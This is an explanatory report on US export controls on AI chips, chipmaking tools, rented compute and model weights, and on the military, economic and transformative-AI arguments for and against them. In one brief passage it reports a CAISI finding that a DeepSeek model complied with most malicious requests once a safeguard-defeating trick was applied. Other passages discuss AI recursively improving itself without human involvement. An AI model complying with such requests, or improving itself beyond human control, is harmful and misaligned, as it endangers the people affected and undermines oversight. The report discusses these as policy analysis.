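# AI export controls: the case from transformative AI and the case from economic rivalry

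## What the export controls cover and the arguments made for them

Export controls are legal rules that forbid selling or sharing listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict sales to China of its most advanced artificial intelligence chips and the machines that make them. Later rules extended to chips in other countries, then to computing power that Chinese companies rent over the internet from data centres abroad. For a while the rules also covered AI models, but only on paper.

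The controls target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer's compute depends mostly on how many AI chips it has and how good they are. A government that can withhold chips therefore has a way to restrict a rival's AI industry, whereas it has no similar control over the rival's researchers or data.

People defend and attack the export controls for very different reasons. Some expect AI to transform the world within years, while others treat it as one more industry in which the American and Chinese economies compete. There is also an older military argument, and most officials combine all three.

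### How a control works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. The Act covers exports, re-exports (sending an item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code, and lists AI chips under 3A090. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to ship a listed item to a restricted destination.

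An applicant's chances depend on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses applications by default. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its facts. When BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, the bureau forecast 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, and it leaves few refusals on record because few companies apply.

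BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to any foreign company or organisation on its Entity List. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the list, 13 entities in all. Contract chip factories then needed a licence to send those firms finished chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Most advanced contract factories are outside the United States, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

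BIS publishes most controls as rules in the Federal Register, which are public and bind everyone. The 2018 Act exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and consult the public first. Many therefore come out as "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS collects comments. BIS filed its latest one on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS does not always write the rules itself. Its press release on the latest rule described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

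BIS can also write to a single company to inform it that it now needs a licence for certain products or customers. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The public often learns of one only when the company tells its investors. NVIDIA did so in August 2022, before any rule on AI chips had been published, after the government required licences to sell its two best data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, to China. BIS can send or withdraw a letter quickly, whereas a rule remains in the regulations until another rule removes it, even if nobody enforces it. The "Diffusion Rule" of January 2025 remained there for 18 months after BIS had disowned it.

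BIS also publishes guidance explaining how it interprets rules already in force. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that they need a license to supply these items to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. The requirement dates from November 2023.

### Chips, machines, rented computing and model weights

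The chip entry covers graphics processors (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's, Google-style tensor processors and custom AI chips. A separate paragraph of the entry covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

Very few firms can make the most advanced products that the export controls cover. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) puts NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU sales above 90%. NVIDIA designs the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them on processes tailored to NVIDIA's designs. The chips are now close to the largest area that a lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon, can expose at once. Making chips of that size without too many defects takes years of practice and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

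Even fewer companies make the machines used to manufacture chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, supply most of the other critical tools. A factory that lacks one essential tool cannot make the chip, so the Dutch, American and Japanese governments can together shut a country out, at least until it builds its own tools. The first American rule covered certain chipmaking equipment as well as chips and supercomputers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) addressed chipmaking equipment again two years later.

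Remote access means renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. Controls on shipping chips to China don't cover it, because no chip enters China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of that gap by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, more than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China.

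Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. They are the hardest of the four to control because a thief or a careless employee can copy them like any other file, without going through a supplier. BIS created the first control on weights in the Diffusion Rule, covering only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the control and deleted the entry in November 2026.

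### How the rules measure a chip

US rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice TPP is the speed on the datasheet times the bit length.

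Take NVIDIA's H200, which belongs to the chip generation that the company launched in 2022. NVIDIA gives its speed on 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a trick in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only speed without it, and in the datasheet for the closely related H100, NVIDIA (2024) notes that speeds are half as high without sparsity. So:

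1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200's TPP is about 15,800. Calculating it from the chip's 8-bit speed gives the same result, since it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. When the results differ by bit length, BIS uses the highest.

The main threshold in the chip entry is a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high "performance density", meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and sell them as a set. The think tank IFP describes the H200 and H100 as almost ten times over the thresholds, which fits the 1,600 threshold.

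The limit on rented computing is also set in TPP. The November 2026 rule applies once a data centre, or a linked group of them, gives Chinese and other embargoed customers more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s.

### From October 2022 to December 2026

Morrison Foerster, a law firm, sees a steady expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The fits and starts take up a good part of the record:

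- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 2023: with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau redraws the chip thresholds, catching models that NVIDIA had slowed down to fit the old ones.
- December 2024: BIS tightens the controls on chipmaking equipment and extends them to high-bandwidth memory.
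- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for AI chips.
- April 2025: the Trump administration stops sales to China of the H20, a slower NVIDIA chip built for that market, and reverses itself in the summer.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of the H200 to China.
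- May 2026: BIS issues its guidance on companies with Chinese parents.
- June 2026: the government issues a directive on AI models.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access, adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

### Three cases for controls

The military case is the oldest. It holds that a country should deny advanced technology to a rival's armed forces and intelligence services, however AI develops. BIS relies on this argument in the November 2026 rule, warning that adversaries could use AI for "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons". One of the rule's exemptions fits this reasoning well. It lets Chinese firms keep renting American chips abroad to run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and posts for social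 media users, because BIS considers this use less dangerous. If the aim were to hold back China's technology companies for commercial reasons, there would be little reason to exempt their core business.

The economic rivalry case is based on market share, revenue, jobs and industrial strength, and on the view that AI is an important but ordinary technology. BIS makes this case officially in the press release on the same rule, where it commits to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The idea is that countries that build on American chips and software will keep buying them, and that the biggest supplier sets the standards.

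The transformative AI case starts from the expectation that transformative AI may arrive within years. This is AI that would change the economy, science or the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme version is superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at almost everything. On this view, what matters most is lead time, the months or years by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, and chip revenue is secondary. Officials tend to address this case indirectly. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, touched on its premise after leaving office, in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that careful management of the rivalry with China could withstand "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence", though he was discussing diplomacy, not chips.

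Recent documents make the transformative case look more official than it is. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). BIS now writes of "advanced SI semiconductors", citing the order in a footnote. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares a national race for Super Intelligence, which may also mean only a race in AI. Use of the term is therefore not evidence that the user expects machines to outthink people.

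Sullivan drew on all three cases in a speech to a technology summit in Washington on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule (Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He made the economic and military cases explicitly. He said that advances in computing were new sources of growth and that the government was spending $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing home. He also pointed to the controls on Russia, which had driven its arms makers to use chips from dishwashers, and said that controls could wear down an enemy's battlefield capabilities over time.

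The case from transformative AI appears only as a hint in Sullivan's remarks. The United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Someone who expects transformative AI might want this because even a small lead in such a technology could decide a great deal. But a general or a chip executive could want the same thing. Sullivan never mentioned superintelligence, and he gave biotechnology and clean energy the same weight as computing. His statement is better read as a point on which all three cases agree than as proof that he accepted the transformative one.

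Sullivan also had a reason for restraint that applies under either case. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with Schneider, the former adviser said the administration had weighed the risk of Chinese retaliation before it acted, and had kept the controls to a "small yard" with a "high fence" to avoid an escalation it might lose. China dominates the supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and could have cut them off.

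The transformative AI case and the economic rivalry case can each support either tighter or looser controls. Someone who expects transformative AI may want to deny China every chip so that the United States develops it first or has time to be careful. Someone else who expects it may fear that the controls speed up a dangerous race, or push China to build a chip industry that nobody can restrict later.

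Economic arguments also support both selling chips to China and restricting those sales, sometimes in the same document. The January 2026 rule relaxed license review for H200 sales to China. According to a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But the rule also caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number that go to American customers, and the seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order. These limits are economic too, because they protect American buyers while chips are scarce.

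## The case for controls from people who expect transformative AI

People who expect transformative AI and want tight controls argue in several steps. More compute produces better models, and chips are the part of AI development that a government can most easily withhold, so a China short of chips will fall behind. The gap may then widen, because AI speeds up AI research. Whoever is ahead will have great power and some spare time to make the technology safe. The evidence for the early steps is good, but it is weaker for the later ones.

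The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He set out the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, and Anthropic restated it in a policy paper, *2028*, in May 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made much the same argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI might automate AI research by about 2027, and he wanted the United States to have a large enough lead that it could use part of it to work on safety. He worried less about chip sales than about Chinese spies stealing algorithms and model weights from American labs.

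### The 2022 decision

Some of this thinking was in the White House earlier. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that President Biden's staff believed America's lead in AI was at stake when they prepared the first controls, and that Biden approved the controls by early 2022. They knew they would have to force allies to comply and might hurt NVIDIA, which was about to start full production of the H100.

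Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech only hinted at the premise that AI would be transformative. He was much more direct in an early 2026 interview with The Wire China, where he said that even before ChatGPT, officials had "conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything" and thought compute was central to an advantage in it. He added that the lead mattered particularly for national security uses. He gave this account years later, when events had made the conviction look wise. Officials probably did expect AI to be transformative in 2022, alongside their military concerns, but it's hard to tell how much that expectation influenced the controls.

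Other considerations determined how strict the controls were. Sullivan told Schneider that officials weighed the risk of Chinese retaliation, wanted a defensible line between security and consumer uses, and needed the support of allies and American companies. He admitted mistakes, such as an early criterion based on the speed of the links between chips, which let NVIDIA sell China an H100 with slower links until the 2023 revision. He also thinks that governments and AI companies are still basing their strategies on unexamined assumptions. If AI that matches or exceeds people is close, it calls for different choices than slow, uneven progress would, and he doesn't see officials working out how confident they are in either scenario.

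### More compute gives better models

The argument starts from scaling laws, which Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document. When a developer puts more compute into training and changes nothing else, the model improves smoothly across a wide range of tasks. Amodei illustrates this with a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain, so limiting a developer's compute should limit its models' abilities by a fairly predictable amount.

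Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching any level of ability. A twofold improvement lets a developer solve 40% of the tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guessed in 2025 that such gains cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. He argues that chips will matter no less as AI gets cheaper, because developers spend the savings on smarter models. If both countries learn the cheaper method, the one with more chips still ends up with the better model.

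R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, put this to the test that month. It came close to American models on some tasks, NVIDIA's share price fell about 17%, and some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones that were 7 to 10 months older. He estimated that a year of normal progress would make a model of equal quality three to four times cheaper, and he judged DeepSeek's to be about two times worse, so a cost eight times lower than that of the American models would have been on trend. His reply is reasonable, but it rests on his guess about the trend and on the cost of an Anthropic model, which he gave only as "a few $10M's".

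The link between chips and AI capability is weakest just after a new training method appears. R1 used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for good answers. Developers were then spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several companies could afford to compete. Amodei expected this "crossover point" to pass as spending rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars. He was describing one method, though, and the next could give a country with few chips another chance to compete.

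Others argue that a shortage of chips will make Chinese labs more inventive. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a lab with more chips will usually find more improvements.

### Why chips are the thing to withhold

Anthropic grants that China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. But China lacks enough good chips, and the few firms that could supply them are under the jurisdiction of the US or its allies. Testifying for Anthropic in a Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described them as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and concluded, as quoted in Quartz, "We should absolutely not be selling chips".

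The controls also try to keep China from making its own advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Washington denied China the chips, then the machines and software for making them, then the components for building those machines.

Amodei argued in 2025 that smuggling, the obvious way around the controls, would be hard to do at the scale needed. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some legal, some bought before a ban and some probably smuggled. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but $10 billion is hard to hide.

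Anthropic's own evidence somewhat weakens that answer. In one case alone, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The answer also doesn't cover renting chips abroad, which requires no smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS is trying to address this with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

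China could also make its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic answers the charge that the controls pushed China into self-reliance by pointing out that Beijing's big subsidy programmes began before the controls. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the controls made the push stronger.

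### How far behind a chip shortage puts a rival

The size of the lag follows from two numbers. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the rival always has 1/*R* as much. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *L* years, when growth has made up the missing factor:

*g*^*L* = *R*, so *L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a rival with a tenth of the compute is about 17 months behind, and one with a third is about 8 months behind. At fourfold growth, the lags are about 20 and 10 months. If growth has sped up since then, the lags are shorter, and at tenfold growth they would be about 12 and 6 months.

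Because the lag depends on the logarithm of *R*, large changes in chip supply change it only modestly. At *g* = 5, doubling *R* adds about five months, whatever the starting point. The consultancy Rhodium Group estimates in *Recursive Self-Denial* that strict enforcement, with no H200 sales, would raise America's compute advantage over China in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By the formula, this would lengthen the lag by about five months.

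Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which at *g* = 5 would require an advantage of 5 to 25 times. It cites a study that projects an advantage of about 11 times if the US tightens its rules, which would give a lead of 18 months. A 24-month lead would require a larger advantage than Rhodium projects even in its most favourable case, where the advantage reaches 17 times by 2030.

The formula also holds only if the rival's algorithms are as out of date as its models. If the rival instead learns every new algorithm immediately, and algorithms multiply the value of compute by *a* each year, both countries' effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *a* each year and the lag shrinks to ln *R* / ln(*ga*). Amodei's team estimated *a* at about 1.68 in 2020. His later guess of 4 seems to include cheaper hardware, which *g* already partly includes, so it is best read as an upper limit. The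 table gives the lag in months for *g* = 5.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | China's algorithms lag like its models | China copies algorithms at once, *a* = 1.68 | China copies algorithms at once, *a* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| 17 | 21 | 16 | 11 |

Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 match three of these rows. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies, the advantage is 5 times, or 3 times if China also scales up its chip production. Under strict enforcement it is 17 times, or 5 times if China scales up. In the first column, strict enforcement therefore adds nine months if China fails to scale up and four if it succeeds.

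Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, shortens the lag further. Anthropic says that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If distillation saves a lab half of its compute, *R* halves and the lag drops by four to five months. In July 2026 Anthropic was warning that Chinese companies were closing the gap quickly this way (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). But a lab can copy only a model that it can query, so it always trails the latest release, and distillation also takes compute.

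In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", which is less than the first column gives for an advantage of 6 times or more. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to distillation, smuggling and rented chips. Someone who doubts the first link could instead take the shortfall as evidence that compute matters less than Anthropic thinks.

A country's total compute also differs from the amount one developer can use for one model. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) includes the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If three American companies split their country's compute evenly and China pooled all of its own, each American company would have three times as much as China, and China's lag would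 fall from 16 months to 8.

### When a lead widens by itself

The argument so far implies a lag of perhaps a year. Amodei wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. By January 2026 he thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

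A head start does not by itself grow longer under recursive self-improvement. If progress accelerates as AI improves, and a rival follows the same path 12 months later, the rival stays 12 months behind. The gap in what the two countries' models can do still widens, because each month brings more progress than the last. The lag in time grows only if the leader passes through each stage faster than the rival later does.

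More compute could have that effect. A country with nine times the chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack therefore sees compute as America's main advantage and a research lead of a few months as a minor one. Anthropic similarly writes that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage".

The self-improvement loop would die out if improvements became harder to find faster than AI added researchers to look for them. Slow experiments that extra AI researchers can't speed up would also weaken it. Theft could end the frontrunner's lead overnight, because a rival that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research would have the same researcher, though fewer copies of it. Rhodium considers the fundamental question in the dispute to be whether self-improvement gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or plays out gradually. Jensen Huang, who ran NVIDIA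 until he resigned in November 2026, thinks it will be gradual. Rhodium judges that AI which builds its successors with no human involved "is not yet possible but may be nearing".

### From a lead to power

Amodei described two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. In one, China gets millions of chips, and both it and the United States have powerful AI. He thinks China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has the larger industrial base. In the other, China doesn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, and they might take a commanding global lead.

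Amodei gives China's factories great weight when the two countries' models are equal, but doesn't mention them when America's are better. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, similarly asks how a small edge in a model becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. He calls the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes the belief that whoever first reaches human-level AI wins as one of the ideas that locked the two countries into their present struggle.

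Anthropic's more concrete evidence is about computer security. In April 2026 it gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software flaws by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a good example of how a lead of a few months can matter a great deal, but it gives less support to the larger claim, since other countries can patch the same flaws once they get a similar model.

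The company also expects AI to make repression easier by replacing the people a police state needs to watch and punish everyone else. But it concedes that China could come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it put them to work faster across its economy and security services. This brings Anthropic somewhat closer to the view that the everyday spread of a technology decides who benefits from it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter critique of the paper, finds little such flexibility in it and accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence.

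### Time for safety

Anthropic also wants a lead because it thinks that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common trick for defeating safeguards was used, compared with 8% for American models. These figures show that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, but not that a close race is the reason.

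In September 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the whole industry to slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the American lead disappears, so anyone who wants to go slower has a reason to slow China as well. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

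A lead of *L* months gives the leader *L* extra months, however it uses the lead. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after *L* months. If the leader goes at half speed, the rival catches up after 2*L* months, by which time the leader has made progress that would normally take *L* months, so the delay is again *L* months. The delay could be somewhat longer if the rival depends on copying, since it slows down when there is less to copy.

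A tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of at most about a year and a half, and the actual lead in 2026 is shorter. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", and he would rather pause and seek an agreement with China.

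The leader may also use its lead to move faster rather than to take more time on safety. Amodei himself observed that when training gets cheaper, companies spend everything they save on smarter models, and it isn't obvious why they would treat a lead differently. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", whereas a lead used to take more time on safety would shrink.

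Export controls therefore can't do this part of the job alone, because something also has to make the leader use the time for safety. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that outside experts test the largest models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government be able to block a release. He wrote that export controls had served to keep options open while the risks were still unclear. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's latest essay adds a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps. Until a law binds Anthropic's competitors, the claim that a lead will improve safety depends mostly on the leading companies' good intentions.

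### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back, and it needs enormous numbers of chips, so it stands to gain when fewer go to China. The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fears to limit competition. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* reduced Amodei's 2025 essay to a preference for all-powerful AI owned by Americans over the same AI owned by China. Amodei concedes part of the criticism, writing in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that after authoritarian governments, the "next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

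Commercial interest doesn't fully explain support for the controls. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate, and it loses customers as a result. Its Senate witness, Tarun Chhabra, worked in government before he joined the company, and Brookings' *Global China* (2022) lists him as the National Security Council's senior director for technology one week before the first chip rule. NVIDIA, which opposes the controls, has at least as much money at stake.

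The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as what Anthropic's models cost to train and how much distillation it detects. The compute gap is easier to check because analysts such as Rhodium make their own estimates.

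## The case from economic rivalry, for selling and for restricting

People who see export controls as a matter of economic rivalry judge them much as they would judge a tariff, but they disagree about whether to sell chips to China. NVIDIA and much of the Trump administration want to sell, because they expect competitors to take over any market a supplier leaves. Trade hawks, who think America has been losing whole industries to China, want to sell as little as possible, because they expect China to use what it buys to replace the seller.

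### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang has made the case for selling more often than anyone. He resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November 2026 (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), and the board brought him back on 23 November (Occhino, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, 2026). He was therefore speaking for the company again on 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that the nation is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

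The argument made by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, starts with revenue. A chip company pays its engineers for years before it sells the first unit of a new design, so more sales let it spend more on the next one. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports that on an earnings call on 28 May 2025, Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, applies the same reasoning to the whole American chip industry. He argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls reduce American firms' market share and revenue, and therefore their research budgets.

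Another argument for selling is that Chinese developers with access to NVIDIA chips will keep building on an American software platform, while those without them will build up a Chinese one. Developers program NVIDIA's chips through CUDA, a set of tools and code libraries that the company has built up since 2006. Code tuned for CUDA must be rewritten to run well, or at all, on a Huawei chip. Developers who use CUDA also make it more useful to others by finding bugs and publishing code.

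Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling chips to China on CNBC in July 2025, when the government was letting H20 sales resume. He said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). The "stack" is everything from the chips up to the AI models that run on them.

Finally, the sellers say that a ban protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that a ban would give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile networks in which Huawei became the leading supplier. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had argued in July 2025 that it was foolish to hand Huawei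 the whole Chinese market when NVIDIA could win a good part of it with an outdated chip.

Few who favor selling chips want to sell all of them. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, NVIDIA's main American competitor, said in 2025 that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", then urged the government to get American technology out into the world.

### The argument for restricting

Robert Lighthizer was the US trade representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, in President Trump's first term. In March 2018 his office found that China pressed American companies to hand over technology in return for market access and supported hacking to steal trade secrets. Trump then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods. In his book *No Trade Is Free* (2023), Lighthizer called for "strategic decoupling" from China, with high tariffs, limits on investment in both directions and tighter control of technology.

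Lighthizer and other trade hawks see a pattern across industries. Beijing picks an industry and gives its companies cheap loans and land. The companies get foreign technology by buying it, forming joint ventures or stealing it. They then build far more factories than the market needs, prices collapse, and foreign competitors without government support close.

Solar panels are the usual example. American, Japanese and German firms led the industry in the early 2000s. Chinese firms bought complete production lines from Western toolmakers and expanded with loans from state banks. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking targets that included SolarWorld, a panel maker that had complained about Chinese prices. By 2022 China's share of every stage of panel manufacturing was above 80%, according to the International Energy Agency.

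Batteries followed a similar course. A123 Systems, founded by researchers at MIT, was an early maker of lithium iron phosphate batteries and had a US government grant of about $249 million. It went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car-parts company bought most of it. Chinese firms now make nearly all batteries of that type.

If the hawks' reasoning is extended to AI, a chip is like factory equipment. A Chinese cloud company that buys an H200 uses it to produce AI services that compete with those of American companies. NVIDIA profits once, from the sale, but Microsoft, Google and OpenAI face the competition for as long as the chip works. People who argue for selling count the chip industry's gain but leave out this loss to its American customers.

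Hawks also care more about production and employment than about revenue, and by those measures NVIDIA is a poor example of a national champion. It had about 36,000 employees worldwide in January 2025, after a year in which it sold $130 billion worth of products. TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. Huang replies that NVIDIA is bringing advanced manufacturing back to the United States.

The hawks' last demand is that American buyers come first while chips are scarce. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales partly meets this demand by capping shipments and requiring a certificate that no American order will be delayed, and a bill in Congress would go further. Huang accepts the principle, saying in his Senate statement that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

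Members of Congress rarely make the economic argument alone. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the race was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by risking national security. Both favour restriction, but more for military reasons than for Lighthizer's.

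### Do Chinese sales pay for NVIDIA's research?

Readers can check the claim about research money against NVIDIA's annual reports. The figures below are in billions of dollars, for financial years ending in late January. The first controls came late in the financial year that ended in January 2023.

| Year to January | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
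| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% | 12.9 |

These numbers include Hong Kong and chips for video games. They are also based on the customer's billing address, so they are only a rough guide to where the chips ended up.

NVIDIA's sales to China more than doubled over the period because it kept selling chips there that it had slowed down to fit the rules. China's share of its revenue still halved, because sales elsewhere grew much faster. NVIDIA's research spending rose to almost two and a half times its earlier level.

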